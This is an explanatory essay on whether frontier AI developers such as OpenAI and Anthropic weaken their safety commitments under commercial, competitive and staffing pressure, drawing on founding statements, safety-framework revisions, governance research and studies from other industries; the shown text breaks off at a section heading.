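# Drift in AI developers' safety commitments after they reach the frontier

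## What careful AI developers promised and why they were founded

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI. All four have published safety commitments, which are promises to do or not do something for the sake of safety. Most of these commitments are voluntary policies that the company wrote and can change.

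Safety was also a reason OpenAI and Anthropic were founded. Their founders thought AI could do enormous damage, but set out to build it anyway. The case for doing so, the entry argument, is that a careful group should build frontier AI because a less careful one would otherwise take its place. A careful developer, in this sense, accepts real losses of speed, money or market share to reduce the risk of catastrophe. People dispute whether the two companies still meet that standard. The usual worry is drift, a lasting decline in the weight a developer gives to safety relative to money, speed or power.

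### The argument in the founders' words

OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges from donors. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) wrote that human-level AI might greatly benefit or greatly harm society, and that nobody could predict when it might arrive. The founders wrote that when it came within reach, it would be important to have a leading research institution that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest", and they hoped OpenAI would become one. They expected that having no investors to repay would make it easier to work for everyone's benefit, and they planned to publish their research and share any patents.

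OpenAI's founders named no careless rival in 2015, so they made only half of the entry argument. OpenAI added to it in its 2018 Charter, arguing that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capability because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Its goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI also worried that the last stretch towards AGI might become a race with no time for precautions, so it made an unusual promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

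A company that honoured that clause would give up nearly everything it competes for, which is why people still cite it. The clause also leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion, because OpenAI decides whether a rival counts as value-aligned and left the specifics to case-by-case agreements.

The current status of OpenAI's stop-and-assist promise is unclear. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five new principles that do not include it. Altman wrote instead that he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI projects on serious safety problems before going further, and that OpenAI must be ready to update its positions as it learns. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) said those five principles guided its work, while the Charter was still on its website. OpenAI has not visibly withdrawn the promise, but it is hard to be confident that anyone there treats it as an operating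 rule.

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and they have stated the argument for entering the field more fully. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants its models to have, includes a short version. Anthropic thinks AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history but builds it anyway, as "a calculated bet". The company holds that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to cede that ground" to others who care less about safety.

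Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a longer version of the argument, based mainly on the needs of safety research. The worst problems may only appear in systems near human level. Some safety techniques only work on large models, and researchers need to see how techniques behave as models grow. If large models are very dangerous, the evidence will probably have to come from large models. The essay concludes that somebody has to work at the frontier and put safety first.

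Anthropic conceded that safety-motivated research might itself speed up dangerous technology. As an example of restraint, it said that it trained the first Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and released it to the public only once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. It also promised to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards.

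Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* calls commercial success central to the company's mission because revenue pays for research on frontier models and gives Anthropic more influence over policy and industry norms. This position is coherent, but it means that a careful developer and an ordinary ambitious one will look alike from the outside much of the time, since both want customers, capital and the best model.

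The case also rested on the hope that rivals would copy good practice. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top", meaning that developers should have to compete over whose systems are safest, and its *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists it among the company's values. There is some evidence that it worked. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) credits the company's 2023 safety policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within months, and with helping to inform early AI regulation. The timing is consistent with this, but Anthropic is assessing its own influence, and the timing cannot show what the other companies would have done without its example. Rivals that copy a leader's stricter rules may also follow it when it loosens them.

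### What the argument takes for granted

Written out in steps, the entry argument looks like this:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI whether or not a given careful group takes part.
2. If the careful group stays out, a less careful one holds its place at the frontier.
3. A place at the frontier gives its holder ways to lower the risk: research on the strongest models, influence over rivals and governments, and control over what happens to its own most dangerous systems.
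4. The group's entry does not speed up the whole field by enough to cancel those gains.
5. The group is still careful when it makes the decisions that matter most.

The founders wrote mostly about the need to be at the frontier and, in Anthropic's case, the risk of speeding up AI development. They wrote much less about whether they would stay careful. In 2015 OpenAI expressed this as a hope about what sort of institution it would become. In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the Core Views essay, the independent researcher Andy Matuschak objected that the company had not discussed anyone's incentives, including those of founders, funders and employees. He argued that all of them would face enormous pressure to accelerate, and that a claim that they would resist it "needs extended justification".

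Anthropic addressed the problem when it announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees that elects part of the company's board. It wrote that public benefit and commercial success rarely conflict in day-to-day decisions. It wanted the Trust for "key junctures" whose consequences would reach far beyond the company. So the founders knew that the hard choices were still to come, and that their good intentions in 2021 might not settle them.

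The delay matters because the benefits of entry arrive at different times. A safety technique that a developer publishes in its second year remains public whatever happens to the developer later. Influence over rivals lasts only while the developer keeps setting a good example. The largest promised benefit comes last, when a company has a model that might be catastrophically dangerous and must decide whether to train it further, release it or stop. OpenAI was founded nearly eleven years ago and Anthropic about five, and neither claims to have already made all such decisions. If a developer is no longer careful by the time it faces them, its founding has added a strong competitor at the frontier, with only the earlier benefits to weigh against that.

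Anthropic's Core Views essay describes a pessimistic scenario in which no one can make very advanced AI safe. The company's job would then be to sound the alarm and help the world's institutions prevent the development of dangerous systems. Anthropic warned that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot, and that such a world might look like a safe one until very powerful systems exist. Deciding so late to sound the alarm could be hard, because the company would have to argue against its own main product on ambiguous evidence, probably at the height of its commercial success.

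### Safety frameworks

Developers have mostly tried to settle such decisions in advance by publishing safety frameworks, which are policies that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework.

Anthropic's original policy centered on if-then commitments. In the standard example, if tests suggest that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company must put stricter safeguards in place against misuse and against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). Anthropic grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels. It defined the second and third levels in detail and left the higher ones largely blank, to fill in once it knew more about the models that would need them. In May 2025 it applied the third level to relevant models.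 That level's safeguards included classifiers, which are filters that check what users ask and what the model answers and block dangerous material.

If-then rules are attractive because people can agree to them before they have to give up much. A developer that promised in 2023 to restrict a model that did not exist yet did not lose a product launch by doing so. The sacrifice comes later, along with the temptation to reinterpret the rule. The strongest form of such a rule is a unilateral pause commitment, a promise to stop training or release when safeguards are inadequate, whatever rivals do. Anthropic gave up its version in February 2026. Some frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets a developer relax a safeguard or a pause because of what rivals have done.

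Frameworks also change often. Anthropic's version history (2026) runs from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.3 in May 2026, with six versions in between. Some of those revisions were small clarifications and one was a complete rewrite, so the number of revisions is a poor measure of drift.

### Who is legally in charge

Three legal forms come up repeatedly in the history of these companies.

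- **Nonprofit control** means that a charity's board has the final say over the business. The charity has no shareholders, and its directors must serve its stated mission.
- **A capped-profit company** is the form OpenAI adopted in 2019 under its nonprofit. Investors could earn up to a fixed limit, and the company owed anything above it to the nonprofit. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* the company explained that the cap was there to remove the incentive to chase unlimited profit and risk deploying something catastrophic.
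- **A public benefit corporation (PBC)** is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic has this form, and OpenAI's business took it on in its later restructuring.

The public benefit corporation form is weaker than its name suggests. Anthropic itself pointed out that the form legally allows directors to consider the public's interests but does not make them answerable to the public. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them.

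### Text, conduct and control

It helps to separate what a developer has written, what it does, and who has the power to decide both. Arguments about drift often go wrong because people treat a change in one of these as proof of a change in another.

Calder AI, an invented developer, has a policy that if a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, outside testers get thirty days to attack the safeguards before release. Two founders hold most of the votes.

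The text of a safety commitment, the developer's conduct and control of the company can each change without the others. Calder's lawyers could replace "thirty days" with "sufficient time" while testers still get thirty days and the founders keep their votes. Or the policy and the votes could stay the same while managers start the clock on an unfinished model, leaving testers only five days with the one the public will use. No document would show that change. The founders could also sell their shares to a fund that needs a quick return. If the policy stayed the same and testers still got their thirty days that year, outsiders might see no effect until the next expensive delay.

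Text is the easiest of these to check, so it gets the most attention. One small change was to a sentence in OpenAI's founding announcement. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the original press release, in which the founders wanted AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same wording from OpenAI's website. OpenAI has since removed "safely" from the copy on its website, and nothing on the page marks the edit.

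A more prominent case is OpenAI's tax filings, which must describe its mission. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that the word "safely" had also disappeared from these filings. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, traced the cut to the 2024 version, which OpenAI shortened to one sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity. Anthropic has also reworded its stated purpose. Willison (2026) found that its 2021 certificate of incorporation committed it to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", whereas the company now refers to humanity's long-term benefit.

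None of these edits shows that a developer ran fewer tests or released a model sooner, but they are a reason to examine developers' conduct. An unchanged policy is also little reassurance if the company that wrote it judges its own compliance. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on Claude's constitution, makes this point about the document, noting that Anthropic "writes it, interprets it, enforces it, and can rewrite it tomorrow". The same is true of most voluntary safety policies, so control over them deserves separate attention.

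People who have followed these companies disagree about how to interpret the changes. Some think success weakens safety commitments, because a developer at the frontier has more to lose by keeping them. Others think developers revised their commitments for good reasons, having learned that some of the original promises were unworkable or poorly targeted. Still others think legal structure can hold a developer to its purpose even under financial and competitive pressure to abandon it.

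## The case that success at the frontier wears commitments away

The strongest form of this view assumes that the people who run a frontier developer care about safety, hire others who care, fund real safety research and believe what they publish. It holds that the developer still keeps its commitments only while they require little sacrifice. Once a commitment threatens the developer's place at the frontier, somebody finds a good reason to change it and usually believes that reason.

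If that is right, safety work should survive wherever it does not delay a model. A developer can give its safety researchers 5% of its computing power and hardly notice, because its other teams keep working in parallel. Holding back a finished model for three months is a much bigger sacrifice, since extra hardware cannot make up the lost time. A developer could therefore have a large and productive safety team and still be drifting. Drift would be easier to see in decisions where being cautious means losing time, customers or money that the developer does not expect to recover.

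Supporters of this view sometimes explain away a real sacrifice as good publicity. If they can do that with any sacrifice, no developer could prove them wrong. To keep the view testable, they need to say in advance which sacrifice would change their minds.

### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced the term "amoral drift" in a 2017 paper about publicly traded companies. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, sets out their argument and adapts it to OpenAI and Anthropic. It credits the law professor Roberto Tallarita with first applying the idea to AI companies.

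Hart and Zingales assumed that shareholders will give up some money to stop their company doing harm, but only to the extent that they feel responsible for the harm. They then considered a bidder who offers a good price for the company and plans to raise profits by dropping its costly efforts to avoid harm.

Suppose a shareholder owns 100 shares and the bidder offers $2 a share above the market price. She would pay $1,000 to prevent the harm if the decision were hers alone. But with so many other shareholders, her shares have perhaps a one-in-10,000 chance of deciding the sale. Multiplied by that chance, her $1,000 comes to ten cents, against the extra $200 she gets by selling. She sells, and so do thousands of others who would have preferred the company to stay as it was. (This is Hart and Zingales's reasoning with invented numbers.) Directors who see this coming drop the scruples themselves,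 so that no bidder can profit by doing it for them. Many directors also think the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value, so the same thing can happen without a bidder.

OpenAI and Anthropic raised money privately from a small number of investors and limited those investors' power over the board. The Harvard chapter argues that the bigger threat came from "superstakeholders", meaning staff and suppliers who own a stake in future profits and can cripple the company by leaving. While a shareholder who disagrees with the board can sell, an engineer can take her skills to a rival and a cloud provider can threaten to withdraw computing power.

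The chapter's main evidence is OpenAI's November 2023 board crisis, when staff threatened to leave for Microsoft and the board reinstated Sam Altman days after firing him. This fits the theory, but the chapter describes its account of what happened as speculative. Staff may have backed Altman out of loyalty, or because they thought the board had handled the firing badly. One crisis at one company is limited evidence for the chapter's prediction that governance tools "will continue to fail" at both companies.

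The wider case for the view rests on five pressures, of which the most obvious is the need for money and machines.

### Investors and computing suppliers

Frontier models cost more to train than donors will give. OpenAI's founders concluded that they could not compete without much more capital, and added for-profit elements to raise it. A developer in that position has to raise money repeatedly, and investors can choose among several developers. They will hesitate to fund a company that might spend billions on a model and then refuse to release it even though the law would allow the release. The company can reassure them or accept less money. Investors don't have to demand anything, because managers who know they will need to raise more money can tell which decisions would make that harder.

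Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged in a memo to staff about seeking investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar that the prospect of money in future rounds could give such investors some soft power over the company. He planned to raise what Anthropic could without making concessions, and to refuse if investors asked for them. The plan is reasonable, but it depends on the company continuing to refuse even as it needs the money more each year.

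*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that venture capitalists spread their money over many companies and count on one or two enormous successes to pay for the failures. They may therefore prefer a strategy with a small chance of a huge return to a safer one with a moderate return. A founder with only one company, or a member of the public who would bear the harm if the risky strategy went wrong, could reasonably prefer the safer one.

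Computing suppliers have more direct power over AI developers. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. Observers think much of Microsoft's investment came as cloud computing credits, which OpenAI could not have spent elsewhere. Google and Amazon have also invested heavily in Anthropic while selling computing to AI companies. These suppliers have their own shareholders to consider, and Microsoft's share price fell when news of Altman's firing broke. Google DeepMind gets its money and chips from its parent company, so it has no outside supplier to fear, but it also can't threaten to leave for another company.

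This pressure should ease in one respect as a developer succeeds. A company with large revenues needs its next investor less, and a company that buys from three cloud providers can afford to lose one. A supplier that has invested billions in a developer also cannot leave without risking a large loss. Dependence on investors therefore better explains the compromises a company makes while it is poor than those it makes once it is rich. For a rich company, the argument has to rest more on pressure from shareholders, staff and rivals.

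### Rivals

Keeping a promise to pause does more harm to a developer's competitive position as rivals catch up. If a developer is a year ahead and pauses for three months, it still leads by nine months. If it is one month ahead, the same pause leaves it two months behind. The benefit also shrinks, because when several companies can build the same dangerous model, one company's pause removes only part of the danger. A developer that makes the promise when it has a comfortable lead, or before anyone knows how close the race will be, may later find that a pause would set it back more and reduce the danger less than it expected.

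The entry argument gives the developer a respectable reason to back out of its safety commitments. If its presence at the frontier makes the world safer, then anything that threatens that presence, including those commitments, makes the world more dangerous. A manager can then sincerely defend a shorter test or an earlier launch as a safety measure. The reasoning has no obvious stopping point, because the developer will still have rivals when the next commitment becomes inconvenient. It is also most persuasive to the people who joined because they found the entry argument convincing.

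Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote in his resignation post that many people at OpenAI had not taken the risks to heart. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the risks but raced anyway, because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish news report in Yeniçağ, reproduces the post at length. In a later interview, quoted by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he said that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, and that this helped to justify pushing ahead.

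His point about paranoia matters because the reasoning depends on a judgement about rivals that a developer has a strong incentive to get wrong. Relaxing a one-sided promise could be the careful choice if rivals are close and careless, but if they are further behind or more cautious than the developer thinks, it has weakened its promise for nothing. Staff at one company cannot easily see how careful another company is, and their own company rarely penalizes them for overestimating a competitor.

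Giving way to competition is therefore weak evidence of drift. How a developer responds to rules that would bind everyone is stronger evidence, since those rules would let it slow down without losing its place. A developer that says only its rivals stop it from being more careful ought to want such rules badly, even when they are expensive to comply with.

### Staff who leave and staff who join

A developer's caution depends partly on who works there. People who object strongly to a decision are more likely to quit over it, so every unpopular compromise removes some of those who would have argued against the next one. The company then hires replacements, and many more people if it is growing. These new hires may care about safety too, but they never worked under the stricter commitments that came before the compromise.

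Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 and founded its rival Anthropic because they wanted a company that put safety more clearly first, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. In May 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike also left the company. They had led its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Leike said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. It disbanded the team after the two left.

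Leike's complaint is the most useful of these as evidence, because he was in a position to know and described a specific resource that OpenAI had promised. The 2020–21 departures show that a group of senior people disagreed with OpenAI's direction, but not how OpenAI's caution had changed since 2015. The founders' account of why they left is also their new company's main selling point.

Coxon's resignation attracted far more attention than either, with more than 115 million views of his post, but it is weaker evidence of drift. He worked on pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon did not accuse either OpenAI or Anthropic of fake safety work. Coxon thought the work was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, and that private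 companies should not be making these decisions alone. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he worried that it would, because a company "under pressure to race" has to cut corners.

Coxon had also been at Anthropic for only four months, so he could describe the company in the summer of 2026 but could not compare it with the Anthropic of 2022. His charge that it was acting irresponsibly could be true even if the company had not drifted, because the level of care it began with could be too little for models that had become far more dangerous.

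A reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, makes the resignation even harder to interpret. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right about what staff believe. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He also said Anthropic was trying its best, and he stayed. He and Coxon broadly agreed on the danger but seem to have differed over whether working there helps, and a resignation shows only what the person leaving thinks about that.

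Resignations are hard to interpret for other reasons too. AI researchers often change jobs for money or interest as well as principle, so a count of departures means little without the departure rate for other staff. Journalists cover safety researchers who quit in protest but not the many who don't. A resignation can also move a cautious person to another developer without making the industry less cautious overall. The 2020–21 group went to Anthropic, and Leike later joined them there. Such departures still hurt the company left behind, but their effect on the field depends on where people go. A resignation may sometimes even make a developer more cautious. Amodei responded to Coxon's resignation with an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, according to the Los Angeles Times.

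Ordinary growth may matter more than any of these exits. Suppose half of a developer's staff are cautious enough to argue for delaying a product. Each year a fifth of the cautious staff leave, compared with a tenth of the others. The company doubles in size every year, and a fifth of its new hires are cautious. After two years, the cautious share has fallen from 50% to about 24%. If cautious staff had left at the same rate as the others, it would still have fallen to about 26%.

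With these invented numbers, hiring accounts for almost all of the drift and protest resignations for very little. The resignations would matter more if the leavers were senior, since one research director can block a launch that twenty new engineers usually can't. The calculation also assumes that people's views stay fixed. A company with a strong safety culture may persuade its new recruits, and a reputation for caution might attract more cautious applicants. Anyone who wants to measure drift through turnover should look at whom a developer hires and promotes, though outsiders can't see this nearly as easily as a viral resignation post.

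### Staff wealth

Start-ups pay people in shares because they don't have enough cash to compete for scarce talent. A salaried employee mostly wants her employer to survive, and may well favour a steady course. If she also owns shares, she gains when a risk succeeds and can lose only the value of her shares when it fails. Skilled AI researchers also hardly need to fear unemployment, so *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that they have less reason than most employees to want their company to play safe.

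The sums are large enough to affect people's judgement. In February 2024, OpenAI staff sold shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. In November 2023, while Altman was out as chief executive, investors had been pulling out of deals to buy staff shares and considering whether to value those shares at nothing. An employee who signed the letter demanding his return might have acted on principle, but she also had a lot of money at stake.

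An employee with $2 million in shares would lose $200,000 if a six-month delay lowered the company's value by 10%. If she has to advise on that delay, she may still recommend it. The worry is that she will look harder for flaws in the evidence for delay than in the evidence for release, without noticing.

Anthropic's share sale has increased the financial stakes. After the first day of trading, the company was worth $1.75 trillion, and Dario and Daniela Amodei were each worth nearly $23 billion, up from just over $14 billion beforehand. The founders have said they will give 80% of their shares to philanthropy, though they are not obliged to. The company also matches shares that employees pledge to charity.

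These pledges probably weaken the personal motive, but they leave much of the pressure in place. Someone who plans to fund malaria nets or AI safety research with her shares still wants the price to go up, and she can feel good about wanting it. If she is a founder, a costly delay would also take money from the causes she cares about.

Wealth can also make dissent easier, because an employee who has sold her shares can afford to object or leave. Coxon quit two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from the company's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, whose conduct he criticised just as harshly. His case shows that money does not stop everyone from leaving or speaking out. It is also what one would expect if the people who care least about the money are the most likely to leave, so that the remaining staff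 care more about it.

One remedy would be to tie pay to safety, giving employees more shares if the company met its safety goals and fewer if it had accidents. The Harvard chapter identifies two difficulties with this. First, safety is hard to measure, so whoever measured it would control a lot of people's pay, and a board that had itself drifted could set easy targets. Second, such awards usually pay out after about three years, while the harm might appear much later. The second problem seems smaller if Hubinger's estimate is roughly right, although the awards would still do nothing about a catastrophe that came after they paid out.

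### Small revisions

People usually judge a new version of a rule against the version it replaces, because that is the one staff know and lawyers have marked up. So a series of small changes can add up to a large one without anyone having to defend the total change.

Calder AI, the invented developer with the thirty-day testing rule, could lose most of that rule this way. Suppose managers propose cutting the testing period by a fifth each year, and the board agrees each time because the new period is nearly as long as the old one. Thirty days becomes 24, then about 19, 15 and 12, and after five years it is just under ten. The board would have refused to cut the period by two-thirds all at once, but it has approved the same cut in five steps that each looked modest.

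Informal promises can erode even more easily than written ones, because there is no original text to compare with. Anthropic's early restraint, which included holding back the first Claude, is an example. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, understood the company to have a policy of not advancing the frontier. In March 2024, it released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as better than its rivals' best models, and its later releases have regularly led the field. Some staff have since described the earlier restraint as a priority of the time and not a commitment. They may be right, but people can't check because Anthropic didn't write it down.

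This pressure produces drift only if the revisions mostly go one way. If Calder's board lengthened the test as often as it shortened it, the changes would roughly cancel out. Supporters of the view have reason to expect more loosening than tightening, because a strict rule delays launches and annoys customers right away, while its benefits are accidents that never happen, which nobody inside the company is rewarded for. But new laws, public scandals and frightening test results push towards stricter rules, so finding the overall direction requires checking the record of actual revisions.

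The obvious way to check for drift is to compare each new rule with the first one and ask what the first would have required of the model the company is releasing now. Comparing safeguards alone would miss some drift, because a developer might add protections every year and still move further from its original promise if the danger from its models grows faster than the protections improve.

### Evidence from other industries

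All five pressures are plausible, but it is easy to tell plausible stories about why organisations behave badly. Economists have tested some of the same ideas on companies with longer histories.

#### Going public and innovation

Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, studied how listing on a stock exchange affects a company's research. The study compared innovative American companies that applied to list and completed the process with others that applied but withdrew and stayed private. Comparing companies before and after they listed would have been misleading, because many list straight after a breakthrough and would look less inventive later anyway.

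The companies that withdrew might have been worse to begin with, so he used chance movements in the stock market. Companies are more likely to withdraw if the NASDAQ, a stock index with many technology companies, falls in the two months after they apply to list. The market's movements in those two months should have little effect on a company's inventions over the next five years, except by affecting whether it lists. He also found that two-month market movements at other times did not predict later innovation.

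Going public reduced the novelty of companies' inventions by about 40%, measured by how often later patents cited theirs. Bernstein's 2011 draft had put the drop at 50%. The number of patents did not change, so the companies were doing as much research but on more conventional projects. Their best inventors became more likely to leave, and those who stayed produced less original work. The companies also hired new inventors and bought others' technology, and purchased patents made up almost a third of their portfolios over five years.

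Bernstein's study supports the turnover part of the argument better than most evidence from within AI, because its design comes close to isolating the effect of going public. Selling shares changed who worked at these companies and what they worked on, without anyone announcing a change of purpose. But the study is only indirect evidence about safety. Patent citations measure originality, and a company could become safer by retreating to conventional projects. Bernstein also found some support for the theory that managers of listed companies avoid risky research to protect their careers. At an AI developer, that caution might reduce speculative safety research, but it might also prevent some reckless launches.

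Acharya and Xu (2014), in *Financial Dependence and Innovation*, found that in industries that depend heavily on outside finance, public companies produced more patents than private ones, and better and more novel ones, which counts against a simple story of decline. Few industries depend on outside finance as much as frontier AI. For a developer short of money, a stock market listing might pay for long-term research, including safety research, that it would otherwise have had to cut. This finding is compatible with Bernstein's, since Bernstein tracked the effect of listing on companies that had applied to list, while Acharya and Xu compared public with private companies in different kinds of industry.

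#### Ownership and pollution

Pollution is a closer match for AI risk, because the polluter keeps the savings and other people bear most of the harm. Shive and Forster (2019) used pollution to test Hart and Zingales's prediction directly in *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*. They linked the financial records of 2,345 American companies to Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) data for 2007 to 2016. About 5% of the companies were private and independent, another 2% were private and backed by private equity, and the rest were public.

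Shive and Forster found that independent private companies emitted less greenhouse gas than public ones, by roughly a third of a standard deviation, after controlling for industry, location, year and several financial characteristics. The result held when they paired each private company with a similar public one. Independent private companies also incurred fewer EPA penalties, though that finding was weaker in the paired sample.

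The study's most important result for AI developers may be that private companies backed by a private equity fund were no cleaner than public ones. OpenAI and Anthropic stayed private for years, but they raised money from venture capital funds and large technology companies, which made them more like the fund-backed companies than like an independent family firm. If the comparison holds, the pressure began when they took outside investment, and a later stock market listing adds less to it than one would think from the headlines. The comparison is imperfect because private equity funds usually control the companies they back, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's investors mostly do not.

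Other results in the study fit the theory less well. Hart and Zingales thought directors give up their scruples partly because they fear a takeover. Yet public companies with strong takeover defences polluted no less than those without. Companies whose share prices reacted more strongly to earnings news did pollute more, which suggests pressure for short-term results matters. But companies with larger boards polluted less, as did those with more mutual fund ownership. On this evidence, outside oversight sometimes restrains a company, and protecting managers from shareholders may not make them more careful.

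The study also compares different companies rather than following the same company as its owners change, so cleaner companies may just prefer to stay private. Shive and Forster adjusted for this statistically and got the same results, but their private companies included many energy cooperatives, which are owned by their customers. Customers who live near the power station have an unusual reason to care about the air. Frontier AI has no equivalent group of owners, and outsiders have no measure like emissions for comparing OpenAI with xAI.

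Investors who want a profit can also make a business safer. Shive and Forster cite research in which restaurants' health inspection records improved after private equity funds took them over, and other research in which workplace safety improved. They caution that the new owners may still have been seeking profit, since food poisoning drives customers away. By the same reasoning, investors in an AI developer should favour reliable models and good protection against embarrassing misuse, because customers pay for those. They have much less reason to pay for protection against a rare disaster whose victims would mostly be strangers.

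#### Ben & Jerry's

Founders who fear this pressure can put someone in charge of guarding the mission, but the law scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter think that is dangerous too. In an abstract reproduced by LexBlog, they argue that OpenAI and Anthropic both take money from profit-seeking investors and then let self-appointed guardians decide how much profit to sacrifice. They say only one other company has tried this, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's while Unilever owned it. They conclude that the guardians there harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they intended.

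Ben & Jerry's is a single example, which is weak evidence, and a broader definition would include more companies. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that foundation-controlled companies are common in parts of Europe, and that some scholars think the foundations help to preserve a company's mission. Still, Ben & Jerry's suggests that a developer could go wrong because its guardians judge badly, even if its investors play no part, and the five pressures don't cover that possibility.

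## The case that commitments were revised, not abandoned

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause if it could not keep the risks from its models acceptably low. People who think success weakens a company's commitments say Anthropic dropped the promise because it threatened the company's place at the frontier. Defenders of the change say that Anthropic had found the promise to be badly designed, and that keeping it could have made the world more dangerous.

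### The defence from inside Anthropic

Anthropic blamed a combination of problems. Its capability thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that they were safe, but the results did not prove that they were dangerous either. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, partly because stronger models had come out by the time the studies finished. Governments had meanwhile become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. The safeguards the policy would have required for stronger models also looked very hard for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was not currently possible.

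The company could have technically kept its promise by setting easy requirements for the safeguards it had not yet defined. It said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy, and that it preferred to restructure the policy openly before its models reached the higher levels.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave TIME a blunter reason, saying it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor, 2026).

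Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and led the work on the new one, wrote the fullest defence. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a large financial interest in the company. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) said the change mainly corrected design flaws. He did not think catastrophic risk from current models was high, and he had known for some time that strong regulation was unlikely.

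Karnofsky was bothered most that some of the targets were out of reach. The rule on biological weapons had worked fairly well because its target was ambitious but achievable. Making a model hard to trick into helping with such weapons took cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have managed it without something like the policy. Other targets applied to more capable models, which Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of building within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the safeguards for those models ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down almost as much.

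These targets also put pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments. If staff concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would require a pause that could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed them. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

Anyone who favours strict promises should take this point seriously, because a company that tests its own models can escape a burdensome rule by finding that it doesn't apply yet. It is also an admission that the people measuring the danger were under commercial pressure. Anthropic relieved that pressure by removing the penalty. It could also have had outsiders measure the danger, but *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, points out that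 the new policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

### Why a pause by one developer might raise the risk

The central argument, which Anthropic put into the introduction of the new policy, runs as follows:

1. The danger to the public comes from all frontier developers together.
2. If one developer pauses and the others carry on, those with the weakest safeguards set the pace.
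3. The developer that paused falls behind. It can no longer do safety research on the strongest models, and governments and rivals have less reason to listen to it.
4. If those losses do more harm than the pause prevents, the total risk goes up.

A careful developer's pause can raise or lower the total risk of catastrophe, depending on how it affects rivals. Suppose the developer's models have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and those of its two rivals have a 3% chance each, for a total of about 7%. A pause removes the developer's 1%. But if the rivals relied on its safety research, and losing it raises their risk to 4% each, the total rises to about 8%. If their risk rose by less than half a percentage point each, the pause would lower the total. It would lower the total further if it alarmed the rivals, or their governments, into taking greater care.

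A developer with a large lead also gives up less by pausing, and its pause removes more of the danger. Anthropic's new policy partly reflects this. According to Williams and Freund, the company will adopt stronger safeguards than its basic ones if other developers do so or if it has a clear lead.

#### Would rivals really carry on?

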